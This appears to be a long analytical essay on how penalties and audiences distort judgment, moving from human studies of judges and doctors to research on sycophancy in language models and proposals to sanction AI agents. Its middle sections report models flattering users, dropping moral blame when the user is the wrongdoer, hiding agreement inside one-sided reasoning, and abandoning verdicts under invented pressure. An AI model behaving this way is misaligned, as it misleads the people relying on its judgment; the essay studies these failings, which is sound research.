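Fox and Staw (1979) ran an experiment on decision-makers whose policy was failing. According to Tetlock and colleagues, the decision-makers were most likely to put more resources into the policy when their jobs were insecure and they answered to a sceptical board of directors. Accountable participants also found it harder than others to write off money already spent and to admit they had made a mistake.

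The decision-makers were already committed to the policy, so they responded to the board's scepticism with defensive bolstering, which means finding reasons to justify a position already taken. They did this even though the board's scepticism should have made the policy easy to drop. The threat to their jobs gave them more reason to defend it.

Part of this may be a sensible response to a badly designed penalty. Suppose a manager has lost £1 million on a project, and spending another £500,000 would give it a one in five chance of bringing in £1 million. On average the company would get back only £200,000, so it should stop. But if the board dismisses managers whose projects fail, she will certainly lose her job if she stops and has a one in five chance of keeping it if she carries on, so the gamble becomes more attractive to her the more she fears dismissal.

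An outsider who sees only the spending can't tell whether she has worked this out or has persuaded herself that the project will recover. In either case, a harsher penalty for failure would make her less likely to report it early. The adviser would be in a similar position if she had called the repair plan fair last week and the author cut her pay for every opinion she withdrew.

### Judges before an election

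Some of the best field evidence on penalties comes from American trial judges. In 39 states, voters periodically decide whether they keep their jobs. These judges sentence many people for similar crimes, and election dates are fixed long in advance, so researchers can check whether sentences change as an election approaches.

In *Accountability and Coercion*, Huber and Gordon (2004) start from the premise that voters know very little about most judges, so a single well-publicised case can decide an election. A Chicago judge lost one in 1986 after acquitting a man accused of attacking a police officer. Overly long sentences rarely become news, because nearly every prisoner says his sentence is too long and wrongful punishments usually come to light years later. But if someone commits another crime after a short sentence, reporters, police unions and victims' groups all have reasons to publicise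 it.

Huber and Gordon predicted that elections would make all judges harsher, even those already harsher than their voters wanted, because the mistakes voters find out about are mostly sentences that were too lenient.

Once every ten years, Pennsylvania voters decide whether to keep each judge, who runs unopposed. Although judges rarely lose these votes, Huber and Gordon found that they gave significantly longer sentences the closer they were to the next one. The study covered 22,095 sentences for aggravated assault, rape and robbery from the 1990s. Huber and Gordon attribute at least 1,818 to 2,705 years of imprisonment to this effect, an average of about one to one and a half months per sentence.

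A penalty can change people's judgment even if no one ever imposes it. Judges who face elections, for example, usually keep their jobs. Huber and Gordon point out that this could be because voters ignore them or because the judges have already done what voters want. They cite a survey of 645 judges in ten states, which concluded that these elections shaped judges' behaviour even though the risk of losing was low.

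Berdejó and Yuchtman (2012), in *Crime, Punishment, and Politics*, studied Washington State, where judges stand for election every four years and may face an opponent. They had data on 276,119 felony cases heard by 265 judges between 1995 and 2006, but concentrated on 18,447 cases of assault, murder, rape and robbery, the crimes newspapers report most. Sentences for these crimes were about 10% longer at the end of a judge's election cycle than at the beginning. The average sentence was 67 months, so the difference is roughly half a year.

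Much of the increase came from a small share of the cases. Washington's guidelines give a range of sentences for each combination of offence and criminal record. Until a court ruling in 2004, judges could go above the range based on their own findings, but afterwards they could do so only if a jury found special circumstances set out in law or the defendant admitted them. Over the whole period, judges went above the range in about 6% of the serious cases, but they did so 50% more often at the end of the election cycle than at the beginning. The effect of an election seems to depend on how much freedom judges have, so tighter rules would presumably reduce it.

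Berdejó and Yuchtman give several reasons to doubt that more serious crimes or tougher prosecutors explain the harsher sentences in election years. Judges who were about to retire, and so faced no election, showed no such pattern. Nor did sentences for less serious crimes, which voters probably care less about. Sentences changed abruptly at the end of the judges' own election cycle but not at the end of other officials' cycles. Courts in neighbouring Oregon, where judges stand for election at different times, didn't follow Washington's pattern.

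Judges don't always become harsher as elections approach. Berdejó and Yuchtman describe research on Kansas, where some judges run as party candidates and others face a simple vote on whether to keep them. Only the party candidates became harsher. This is hard to reconcile with Pennsylvania, where judges became harsher even though they faced only a simple vote.

It is less obvious that the longer sentences were worse, because judges may be too lenient when voters aren't watching, and elections may correct them. In national surveys from 1972 to 2006, about 83% of Americans said their local courts were not harsh enough. But that opinion seems to depend partly on how little people know about the cases. In an experiment Huber and Gordon cite, almost everyone who read a newspaper report of a sentence wanted a harsher one, while far fewer of those who read a detailed account of the court proceedings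 thought it too lenient.

We can also test sentencing without knowing the right sentence, because what a robber deserves doesn't depend on the date of the judge's next election. If a judge would give him 60 months in one year and 66 months three years later, at least one of those sentences is wrong. The researchers compared averages across many cases, so they can't identify which sentences were affected, but the pattern is hard to defend as good judgment.

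Judges have good reason to take the threat of losing re-election seriously. *Electoral Connection in Court* (2023) found that judges whose districts became more conservative, but who didn't change their sentencing, were re-elected less often. This resembles Maskin and Tirole's model of pandering, where voters decide before they can learn whether the official was right.

Politicians blame intelligence agencies both for missing threats and for raising false alarms, even though the events agencies have to predict may be unpredictable. Tetlock and Mellers call this "accountability ping-pong" and argue that it encourages agencies to make symbolic changes instead of real reforms.

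### Doctors and lawsuits

Doctors practise defensive medicine when they order tests or treatment mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Its extent is hard to measure because patients can sue almost any doctor, so researchers lack a comparison group.

*Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) estimates that immunity from lawsuits reduced inpatient spending in the American military health system by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. Active-duty soldiers treated in military hospitals can't sue for negligent care. Their family members can, even when they use the same hospitals, and so can soldiers whom the system sends to civilian hospitals. Frakes and Gruber compared these groups and also used the closure of hospitals on some bases, after which patients nearby had to go elsewhere for reasons unrelated to their health. They describe the evidence as suggestive.

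If the estimate is right, the threat of a lawsuit led doctors to provide extra care that did patients no visible good. The reason may be similar to the one for judges. Patients seldom complain about an unnecessary scan but may well sue over a missed tumour. Similarly, an adviser whom tenants could sue might ask for a surveyor's report before giving any opinion on the repair plan, even if a surveyor could tell her nothing about fairness.

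The study suggests that, for doctors who are already accountable in other ways, adding the threat of a lawsuit can raise costs without improving results. It doesn't show that doctors would do equally well if they answered to nobody, because doctors in military hospitals still have superiors and colleagues who can question their decisions, and most doctors presumably care about their patients. The extra care given under threat of a lawsuit may also have had benefits too small for the researchers to detect.

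### Where penalties work

Defenders of penalties can reply that people would be lazier and more corrupt without them, and that preventing this justifies some excessive caution. Good evidence supports the claim about corruption.

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) reports a randomised experiment on more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia. Olken measured theft by comparing officials' reported spending with independent engineers' estimates of each road's actual cost. Raising the chance of a government audit from 4% to 100% reduced the missing share of spending by eight percentage points. Encouraging villagers to take part in monitoring had little effect on average. However, the audits also led to more of the officials' relatives getting jobs on the projects.

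Elections can have a similar effect. Ferraz and Finan (2011), in *Electoral Accountability and Corruption*, used audits of local governments in Brazil to compare mayors who could stand again with those who had reached their term limit. Those who could stand again misappropriated 27% less money. Mayors in their first and second terms differ in other ways, including experience, so this is weaker evidence than Olken's experiment. Still, the threat of losing office seems to have made Brazilian mayors more honest, while a similar threat made American judges' sentences vary with the timing of elections.

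The difference probably lies in what the official already knows and what someone else can check. A mayor who takes money from a school budget knows that it is wrong and how to stop, and an auditor can go through the accounts. A judge deciding whether to sentence a robber to five years or six may not know which is right, and voters know even less. The threat of losing office shows her which sentence is safer for her, without helping her judge what the robber deserves.

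Many judgments involve both kinds of question. The author can easily check whether the adviser has read the repair bills, so a penalty for failing to read them would probably make her more careful. If he also penalises her for reaching the wrong verdict on fairness, he will usually be the one who decides which verdict is wrong. The same distinction applies to judges. The sentencing studies didn't examine whether elections discourage bribery or neglect, so a state that abolished elections to get more consistent sentences might lose a deterrent to both.

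### Judging people who have done us a favour

Lu and colleagues ran the closest test of how accountability affects moral judgment. They found that people think better of a wrongdoer when they benefit from the wrongdoing, a bias most people wouldn't recognise in themselves. In the first of their five studies, a short lesson about this bias stopped participants from favouring someone whose unfair decision had saved them money. The next three studies, with 2,239 participants in total, tested accountability instead, and the fifth tested accountability and the lesson together.

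The second study reused the set-up of the first. Some participants learned at the start that they would have to share their impressions of other people, and later that they would have to justify their ratings in writing. The others were promised that no one, not even the researchers, could trace their answers.

The remaining studies used short stories about people such as a student who cheats in an exam or a politician who takes bribes. The participant stood to gain from the wrongdoing in only one of two versions. Accountable participants expected to explain their judgments to an experimenter in a recorded online interview. In the fourth study everyone expected an interview, but half had to base their reasons on social and ethical standards such as justice.

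The table shows average ratings of moral character on a scale from 1 to 7. In the second study, the person who didn't benefit the participant had acted fairly. In the other studies, everyone the participants judged had done wrong.

| Study | Participants | Conditions compared | Rating if participant benefited | Rating if participant didn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 967 | Written reasons or anonymity | 4.33 | 4.13 |
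| Third | 644 | Interview or no mention of one | 3.10 | 2.73 |
| Fourth | 628 | Interview, with or without an appeal to justice | 3.36 | 2.97 |
| Fifth | 641 | Interview about reasoning, interview about accuracy, or none, each with or without the lesson | 3.04 | 2.67 |

The bias appeared every time, and no form of accountability clearly reduced it. In the third study, people who strongly expected an interview gave wrongdoers about the same ratings as people who didn't expect one. Teaching people about the bias also failed to reduce it in the fifth study. Lu and colleagues think this may be because the first study compared an unfair decision with a fair one, while the fifth compared only wrongdoers. Teaching is therefore a less reliable remedy than the first study suggested.

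Lu and colleagues suggest that people like someone who has done them a favour, judge that person accordingly, and find reasons afterwards. If they don't know the favour influenced them, they can give those reasons in good faith. Preparing for an interview then helps them better defend a judgment they have already made. This resembles defensive bolstering, except that the commitment is a feeling they may never have put into words.

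These results support only limited conclusions. Only two of the three accountability studies, with 1,611 people, compared accountable participants with unaccountable ones. Everyone in the fourth study expected an interview, so it shows that the bias can survive accountability but not whether accountability reduced it. In the third study, even participants who had heard nothing about an interview rated their expectation of having to explain themselves at 4.61 out of 7, compared with 5.50 for those who had. The study therefore compared people who thought an interview likely with people who thought it possible.

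The third and fifth studies may also have been too small to detect a modest reduction in the bias. Lu and colleagues chose the number of participants so that they could detect the bias itself, and detecting a modest reduction usually takes many more people. The second study was large enough to detect an effect as big as the lesson had in the first. But participants who benefited from the unfair deduction tended to see it as fairer than other participants saw the fair one, so some of them may not have thought they were excusing anything.

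Accountability has reduced a similar bias before. In an experiment that Lu and colleagues cite, expecting an interview stopped people from rating those who shared their attitudes as more moral. Lu and colleagues suspect that their own online participants felt anonymous and had little reason to care, since they were paid the same whatever they said. They acknowledge that the accountability in their study involved no outside scrutiny or consequences. They recommend testing stronger versions, with review by colleagues, oversight by superiors or public exposure, so that biased moral reasoning has greater consequences.

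Such tests would be valuable, but the evidence on judges is a reason not to assume the tests would succeed. Elected judges already face public exposure and can lose their jobs, and those pressures introduced an influence unrelated to the crime.

Penalising the right people would also be difficult. Lu and colleagues could see the bias only by comparing hundreds of participants who benefited with hundreds who didn't. An interviewer who heard one participant call a bribe-taking politician fairly honest couldn't know whether she would have been harsher if she had gained nothing from the bribe. If he penalised every lenient answer, participants could protect themselves by condemning everyone, including people who deserved leniency. He would do better to give the same case to someone with nothing to gain and compare the two answers.

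## Evaluator approval and sycophancy in language models

Researchers can ask a language model to judge the same case twice, once with a favour at stake and once without, and the first answer won't affect the second, because the model carries nothing from one conversation to the next unless someone supplies a record. This lets them look for sycophancy case by case. Lu and colleagues couldn't do this with their participants, because a person's first answer may affect the second. Models often judge users more kindly than strangers, partly because of the ratings that developers use in training.

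### How ratings become agreement

Suppose a user writes that splitting the lift charge equally among tenants is obviously fair, and a model drafts two replies. One agrees, and the other points out that the ground-floor tenants never use the lift. A rater who also believes in equal shares will probably prefer the reply that agrees.

Developers train a reward model on raters' choices between replies. The model gives each reply a score, and the difference between two scores should predict which reply raters will choose. Under a common formula, the Bradley-Terry model, if raters choose the agreeing reply with probability *q*, its score is higher by ln(*q*/(1 − *q*)), or about 0.41 if they choose it 60% of the time. The score reflects how much raters liked a reply but not why, so a reply can score as highly for agreeing with the user as for being accurate.

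Developers then train the language model to write high-scoring replies while staying fairly close to what it would have written before. Shapira and colleagues show that, in the ideal case, this training multiplies the original probability of each reply by *e*^(β*r*) and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The reply's score is *r*, and β measures how hard the developers push for high scores. If all agreeing replies have one score and all correcting replies another, training multiplies the odds of agreement by (*q*/(1 − *q*))^β.

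In an invented example, a model agrees with a user's false belief 20% of the time before this training, and raters prefer the agreeing reply 60% of the time. With this same mild preference, training raises the model's rate of agreement to 27% if β is 1 and 65% if β is 5. A model that agreed only 1% of the time before training would reach just 7% with β at 5. Shapira and colleagues likewise find that training has little to amplify when a model is confident of its answer whatever the user thinks. Models' answers to moral questions are probably less settled, so raters' preferences would be able to change them more.

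Developers can get a similar effect without changing the model's weights by having it write many replies and showing the user only the highest-scoring one. The more replies it writes, the more the choice depends on unusually high scores. If a few replies that agree with the user score very high, one of them can be chosen even if replies that correct the user score better on average.

### How much raters prefer agreement

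Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found early evidence that people somewhat prefer replies that match the user's beliefs, other things being equal, though they also favor truthful replies. They described pairs of replies by 23 features and used these to predict which reply people had chosen in a collection of ratings from Anthropic. Their predictions were right 71.3% of the time, about as often as those of a preference model with 52 billion parameters.

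Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, checked whether raters favour agreement even when the user is wrong. They used a language model to classify users' claims and to grade replies on a scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often people preferred the more agreeable of two replies than the less agreeable one.

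| Collection | Who rated the replies | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | Crowdworkers imagining that they had written the request | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of an open website | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Raters' overall preference for agreement was weak, and much of it concerned claims that deserved agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that it is too broad to say that people generally reward flattery and models learn to flatter. But the training formula shows how even a mild preference can grow, and the preference on Chatbot Arena was not mild when users made invalid moral claims. Visitors to that site rate replies to their own questions, so they are much like the man who wrote the repair plan when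 he decides what the housing adviser's opinion is worth.

The moral figures depend on which moral claims a language model judged invalid. Its grades for inappropriate agreement matched human labels about 92% of the time, but the labelers may have shared some of its assumptions.

Ratings from models, like ratings from people, can encourage sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model turn values such as empathy and social harmony into grading rules, then used those rules to train a small model. Rules that emphasised a value produced about 3 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than rules that suppressed it. The researchers had picked these values because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. Emphasising randomly chosen values increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

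In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it had made the model too flattering and agreeable. According to reports cited by Shapira and colleagues, this happened because training gave too much weight to short-term signs of what users liked. Users can tell at once whether a reply is pleasant, but they may need weeks to find out whether the advice was good.

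Developers can also increase sycophancy without rewarding agreement. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* describes a 2026 study in *Nature* by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, who trained models to be warm. Expressions of sadness and other personal cues made models less accurate on factual questions and more likely to agree with users' false beliefs, and warmth training made this worse.

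### Moral verdicts to the user's face

*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* tested seven models on 200 posts from a Reddit forum about quarrels. The study first asked each model to evaluate "the narrator", using five different wordings and taking the majority verdict. It then gave each model the same post as a message from a user, with no instructions, and had another model classify whether the reply implied that the user had acted wrongly.

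Llama 3.3 had blamed the narrator in 87.5% of the posts, but dropped the blame in 46.3% of those when it replied to the user. GPT-5 dropped it in 40.6% of the posts where it had blamed the narrator, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which changed least, in 27.7%. The models rarely changed their judgment in the other direction. Llama blamed the user in 4.0% of the cases where it had cleared the narrator, GPT-5 in 3.5% and Claude in none.

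Claude had cleared only about 12 narrators, so its zero means little by itself. But random variation would not explain the overall pattern well. If a model blames 94% of narrators, as Claude did, random changes should overturn a larger share of its few favourable verdicts than of its many unfavourable ones, but the share of favourable verdicts overturned was smaller.

Some of the shift may have come from the change in instructions. Only the first prompt asked for an evaluation, and a reply that offered sympathy without implying blame counted as clearing the user. The harsher verdicts weren't necessarily better. Claude blamed 94% of the narrators and Qwen 2.5 only 58% of the same people, so at least one of them was often wrong. The experiment shows that models judge users and strangers by different standards, but it can't show which is right.

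When the researchers also told the models how the user had been feeling, the models dropped their blame more often, by an average of 12.9 percentage points for loneliness, 10.3 for distress and 7.8 for joy. A user's loneliness may be a good reason to word criticism gently, but it doesn't change whether he cheated his flatmate.

With 400 posts containing unpopular opinions, the models rarely went from disagreement to full agreement. They more often found some merit in the opinion or avoided taking a position, for example by moving to a less contentious topic. When the user was angry, the share of GPT-4o's disagreements that turned into no position rose by 63.2 percentage points, although it had initially disagreed with fewer than 40 posts.

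Tetlock's participants conformed by moving towards their partner's view. A model that avoids the question instead is more like an adviser who responds to the lift charge by remarking how stressful shared buildings can be. She hasn't lied, but the author leaves thinking she had no objection.

The models also resemble people who make what Tetlock called "elastic-band shifts", returning to their own view once the audience has gone. A model that avoids criticizing a user's conduct will still criticize the same conduct when it seems to be a stranger's. This conformity is easier to detect than the kind in which people persuade themselves, because anyone can ask the model again in a new conversation.

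### Reasoning that corrects and reasoning that conceals

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this makes them more independent or only better at defending what the user thinks. The study gave six models 3,096 questions with correct answers and 3,076 without, including everyday moral dilemmas. Some prompts added the user's guess ("I think the answer might be...") and others attributed a suggestion to a Stanford professor. The models either answered directly or reasoned step by step first.

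On the factual questions, the suggested answer was always wrong. The table shows how often a model that had answered correctly without a suggestion switched to the wrong answer when given the suggestion.

| Model | User's guess, direct answer | User's guess, reasoning first | Professor, direct answer | Professor, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.1% | 17.2% | 16.0% | 25.1% |
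| Gemma 2 9B | 21.9% | 14.5% | 50.4% | 23.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 32.1% | 23.9% | 77.3% | 44.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.5% | 25.1% | 50.7% | 18.4% |
| o3-mini | 5.5% | 1.3% | 21.8% | 11.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 38.3% | 8.2% | 83.9% | 20.7% |

Reasoning made five of the six models less likely to give in, often by a large amount, but made Claude 3.5 Sonnet more likely to. These models are now old, so the direction of the effect matters more than the percentages. The models followed suggestions more often on questions without correct answers, though reasoning generally reduced this too.

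When reasoning didn't prevent a model from agreeing with a suggested answer, it often disguised the agreement. On factual questions, the model typically argued for a different answer, or for none, and then abruptly chose the suggested one. Less often, it made an arithmetic mistake or invented a fact that supported the suggestion. On moral and other subjective questions, it tended to list the advantages of the suggested option and leave out the drawbacks. This is harder to notice than a contradiction, because a one-sided moral argument can look like a sincere opinion.

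Feng and colleagues looked for these faults only in answers that ended in agreement. Independent answers to the same dilemmas may also be one-sided, so one-sidedness alone wouldn't prove that an answer was sycophantic. Length, vocabulary and sentence structure wouldn't help a rater much either, because they hardly changed when the prompt contained a suggestion.

For three models, the researchers could also estimate from internal activity which answer the model was leaning towards as it reasoned. Some leaned towards the user's suggestion before writing anything. This lean grew stronger during reasoning when the final answer agreed with the user, and reversed when reasoning corrected the answer. The text of corrected answers usually did not mention the suggestion, so checking only for an explicit rejection would miss most of the corrections.

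This partly resembles defensive bolstering. Tetlock's participants defended policy ratings they had already given, whereas these models reasoned before answering. But if a model already leans towards the user's answer, its reasoning can serve the same purpose as a participant's excuses. Another difference is that participants who thought before answering conformed more to a partner's known views, while most of the models that reasoned first conformed less. Reasoning may simply have corrected answers that the models got wrong when they answered immediately, but that wouldn't explain why they also improved on questions without a correct answer.

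### Verdicts under pushback

People often defend a verdict they have already given. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study by researchers at Meta, tested what language models do after giving one. Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged such things as whether a text was harmful, toxic or written by AI, and the researchers then challenged each verdict for up to ten turns.

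Trivial changes, such as asking again or adding random characters to the instructions, altered 2% to 9% of verdicts. Scripted challenges altered 25% to 71%, depending on the model, and challenges from another model that adapted its arguments to the conversation altered 62% to 91%. The most effective opening challenge was a false claim that three independent reviewers all disagreed, which immediately changed about 27% of verdicts. Repeating mild doubts had little further effect after the second turn.

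A model that judges consistently can still be easy to persuade. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most consistent of the nine models when nothing of substance changed, but it abandoned 44% of its verdicts under sustained pressure.

These models changed their verdicts when challenged, whereas Tetlock's participants held to their positions, but the comparison is rough. The researchers tested no people, and they deliberately chose difficult cases. On a more ordinary sample from one set, the share of verdicts changed by scripted challenges was 5 to 13 percentage points lower, though adaptive arguments worked about as well as on the difficult cases. The social situation also differs, because an adviser who reverses herself may lose the author's respect, whereas a reversal counts against a model only if its evaluators mark it down.

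Between 56% and 63% of the verdict changes under scripted pressure moved away from the correct answer, as did 70% of those under adaptive arguments. This could happen even if the judges didn't prefer bad objections to good ones and were just poor at telling them apart. If a judge starts out right in 60% of cases and pressure overturns right and wrong verdicts at the same rate, 60% of the changes will be for the worse. Judging objections poorly would still be a serious fault in a system that hears appeals, because the most persistent people would win.

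The verdicts most likely to change were those on which the nine models had disagreed from the start. Many moral disputes would probably fall in that group. A single expression of doubt overturned 14.0% of verdicts when the judge had only two options, but caused a large move in 0.5% of cases when it used a five-point scale. After ten turns the figures were 26.7% and 12.3%, so a finer scale seems to delay the change more than prevent it.

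### Considering the opposite view

Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, tested something close to preemptive self-criticism in models. They asked six models contested yes-or-no questions and added a sentence suggesting that the answer was yes or that it was no. Their score is the base-10 logarithm of how many times as often a model says yes when the sentence suggests yes as when it suggests no. A score of 0 means the suggestion made no difference, and 1 means a tenfold difference.

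The remedy consisted of five steps with ten worked examples. The model had to identify what the user was suggesting, consider what the answer would be if the user had suggested the opposite, reason from general knowledge, say what it would answer if it ignored the user, and then decide. When users sounded certain, Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 1.40 (about a 25-fold difference) to 0.02. Most other models also ended up near zero, but Gemma 3 still scored 0.37, and Claude Haiku 4.5, which already tended to contradict confident users, contradicted them even more.

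Bhalla and Gligorić compared these steps with a plain instruction not to be sycophantic, and the model given that instruction could answer with only one word. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from having room to reason rather than from considering the opposite view. Feng and colleagues' results suggest that reasoning alone would have helped.

No model in these experiments was told that a critic with unknown views would review its answer. Bhalla and Gligorić's models considered another view because the prompt required it, while Tetlock's participants did so because they expected a conversation. A closer test would give models the same disputes with no mention of a reviewer, with a reviewer known to side with the user, or with a reviewer whose views are not stated. The results would need careful interpretation because a model might be responding to a suspicion that it was being tested.

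### Hiding what the user thinks

Telling a model not to be sycophantic is unreliable. In Bhalla and Gligorić's experiment, the instruction helped some models but made Llama 4 more sycophantic. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) reports that it could also bias a model against the user.

Christian and Mazor wrote 60 disputes between two people, such as flatmates who disagree about when to wash the dishes, and included both sides of the story in every prompt. They changed only the labels, so that each party was sometimes "me" and sometimes "them". GPT-4.1 favoured whichever side belonged to the user. The average shift was large enough to raise a party's chance of winning from 1% to 99%. When Christian and Mazor told the model not to be sycophantic, it favoured the other side instead, by a smaller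 but still substantial amount.

The models remained sycophantic when asked to ignore which side was the user's, or to imagine that they didn't know. People also struggle to set aside something they know, but a fresh copy of a model can judge the dispute without knowing which side is the user's. Christian and Mazor gave such a copy the dispute with the parties renamed "Person D" and "Person Q", then showed its verdict to the original model. GPT-4.1 accepted the verdict 79% of the time, and its bias became much smaller than under any of the instructions.

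The bias persisted, with GPT-4.1 accepting 83% of the verdicts that favoured the user and 76% of those that didn't. Christian and Mazor take this as a sign that the model was sometimes knowingly sycophantic. But a model that combined the copy's verdict with its own existing bias would produce the same pattern, so "knowingly" may be too strong. A developer could avoid the problem by giving the user the blind verdict directly.

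In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) hid the user's opinion more simply, by turning assertions about hobbies, relationships and health into questions before the model answered. On their statistical scale, where lower is better, replies to the original assertions scored 1.13. The score fell to 0.51 when the model was told not to be sycophantic, to 0.16 when it first rephrased the assertion as a question, and to −0.55 when a separate model did the rephrasing and passed on only the question. Using a separate model probably helped more because the model that replied never saw the assertion.

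Two language models assigned the scores, based partly on excessive agreement and flattery. A neutral question contains no opinion to agree with, so some of the improvement may come from the scoring method. But a user can try this remedy without technical knowledge. The author could ask "Is it fair to charge every household equally for the lift?" without mentioning that he wrote the plan.

Small differences in wording can change how often a model agrees with a user. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models about 20 personal decisions, such as what to name a cat or which job to take. In five of six model families, the newest models agreed less when the user added "right?" than when the user asked a neutral question. Claude Fable 5, for example, agreed 32 percentage points less often. But when users said they had already settled on an option and then asked whether it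 was better, 105 of the 106 models agreed more, by 24 points on average.

Parikh's questions had no wrong answers, and approving of a cat's name does little harm. But the results suggest that recent models resist the phrase "right?" while still giving in to the same pressure when it is worded differently. A developer who tested only that phrase could easily conclude, wrongly, that sycophancy had been solved.

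Information about a user can affect a model's answers much as the user's stated opinion does. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a profile of the user just before a question increased inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. A conversation with a different user also increased it, while a long analytical text slightly reduced it. Services that store information about their users may therefore have to choose what the model sees when someone asks for a judgment.

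### Changing what training rewards

Hiding opinions doesn't change the model's weights, so developers have also tried changing the training. In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) trained models on artificial examples meant to discourage them from copying users' opinions. The models then repeated users' answers less often on questions without a correct answer, and stopped endorsing sums they could identify as wrong. The method worked best when the researchers removed examples with claims that the model couldn't identify as true or false.

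Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, worked on the reward model instead. They identified signs of sycophancy in its internal activity and subtracted a penalty from its score when those signs appeared, which made several open models less sycophantic. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop training from increasing sycophancy. They define sycophancy as agreement with false beliefs, so a developer applying this penalty to the lift charge would first have to decide whether equal shares are fair.

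Choosing different evaluators is a promising alternative, but the evidence for it is indirect. The raters in Community Alignment slightly preferred less agreeable replies to invalid moral claims, while visitors to Chatbot Arena strongly preferred more agreeable ones. The two datasets contain different questions and replies, so the difference may not be entirely due to the raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend using more representative raters and reweighting the data so that training doesn't reward agreement where users need correction.

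### When the user is right

A model that never changed its answer would do well on many tests of sycophancy but would be a bad adviser. Feng and colleagues suggested only wrong answers on factual questions, so a model could have avoided sycophancy by ignoring every suggestion. In *Jagged Judges*, about 40% of the verdicts that changed under scripted pressure changed for the better, and a judge that never changed its verdict would have missed those corrections.

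Another person's opinion can be good evidence even without an argument. In the worked example, the author's disagreement alone gave the adviser reason to be less confident. If three independent reviewers really had disagreed with a model's verdict, reconsidering would have been sensible. The researchers made up the reviewers, but the model had no way to check.

Users also have information that a model lacks. Suppose the author replies that the ground-floor tenants use the lift to reach a shared roof terrace. If this is true, the adviser should change her mind, and a model that held its position to avoid sycophancy would give worse advice. Li and colleagues' definition of sycophancy covers giving in to repeated prompting but not this kind of revision.

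Bhalla and Gligorić checked whether their five steps had made a model unresponsive to evidence. When they gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 explicit evidence for or against a claim, its answers still responded to the evidence but no longer followed the user's tone. This is encouraging, but they tested only one model and one set of debate questions.

Moral arguments are harder to classify because they may add no facts. The author might say that neighbours who split every bill by use soon stop thinking of themselves as neighbours. A model that then accepts equal shares may be responding to a good point or to his preference. Researchers could learn more by having an upstairs tenant, a ground-floor tenant and a stranger make the same argument in separate conversations. If the model changes its verdict only when the speaker wants equal shares, the argument probably wasn't the cause.

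## Sanctions and liability aimed at AI systems

Some lawyers and AI researchers want to go beyond training on ratings and penalise AI systems that cause harm, hoping the threat will prevent some of it. They are mostly thinking of agents, AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision, such as organising an event or managing a computer network. But the same penalties could apply to a system that tells people whether a repair plan is fair.

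### Making the AI system pay

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that the law should be able to punish AI agents directly, as well as the people behind them. It compares an agent to a supermarket employee who goes on a killing spree. Holding only the supermarket liable would do little good, because managers can't read employees' minds or watch them all day, whereas the employee can choose not to kill. People who make or use AI agents often can't predict what the agents will do either, and checking every decision would defeat the purpose of using one.

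Arbel and colleagues expect agents to respond to penalties because agents already adapt to obstacles and costs. If one tool is slow, a capable agent switches to another. A fine would be another cost, and would deter the agent if it interfered with the agent's goals and the agent knew about it beforehand. On this view, the agent would not need to be conscious or specially trained on the law.

The penalty also has to reach the agent that did wrong. Arbel and colleagues imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna gets the blame for whatever either does. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't change Betty's behaviour. AI agents are harder to tell apart than twins, because one model can run as thousands of copies, which can start other agents and then disappear.

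Arbel and colleagues propose the "A-corp", a company that people own but AI systems run. It could own money and computing power, sign contracts and pay damages, and an action would count as the company's only if it had a secure digital certificate. The AI systems in charge would need those resources whatever their goals, so Arbel and colleagues expect them to avoid losing the resources in lawsuits and to share control only with systems that have the same goals. A-corps that failed to do this would eventually run out of money.

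In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) worry more about agents that have no owner to sue. An agent that earned enough to pay for its own servers could keep running for years after its owner died. Maritime law has long dealt with a similar problem. If a ship causes damage and its owner is abroad or hiding behind shell companies, a court can seize the ship and sell it to pay the claim.

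Leibo and colleagues suggest requiring agents to have registered capital or insurance. They call this a "digital peculium", after the fund that a Roman slave owner could set aside for a slave to use in business. Authorities could also cut an agent off from communication networks, make it pay for computing power, or cancel its registration so that law-abiding businesses would refuse to deal with it. Such sanctions might deter harm, satisfy people's desire for retribution, remove faulty systems or correct them.

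Cancelling a registration removes a faulty system whether or not the system has preferences. Deterrence works only if the system expects the penalty and chooses differently as a result.

The size of the fund also affects how well liability deters an agent. Suppose an agent can save £10,000 by skipping a safety check, but doing so creates a 10% chance that it will owe £200,000 in damages. The expected cost is £20,000, so an agent that cares only about money should do the check. But if its liability is limited to a fund of £50,000, the expected cost is only £5,000, which is less than it saves by skipping the check. The Roman fund capped the owner's liability in the same way.

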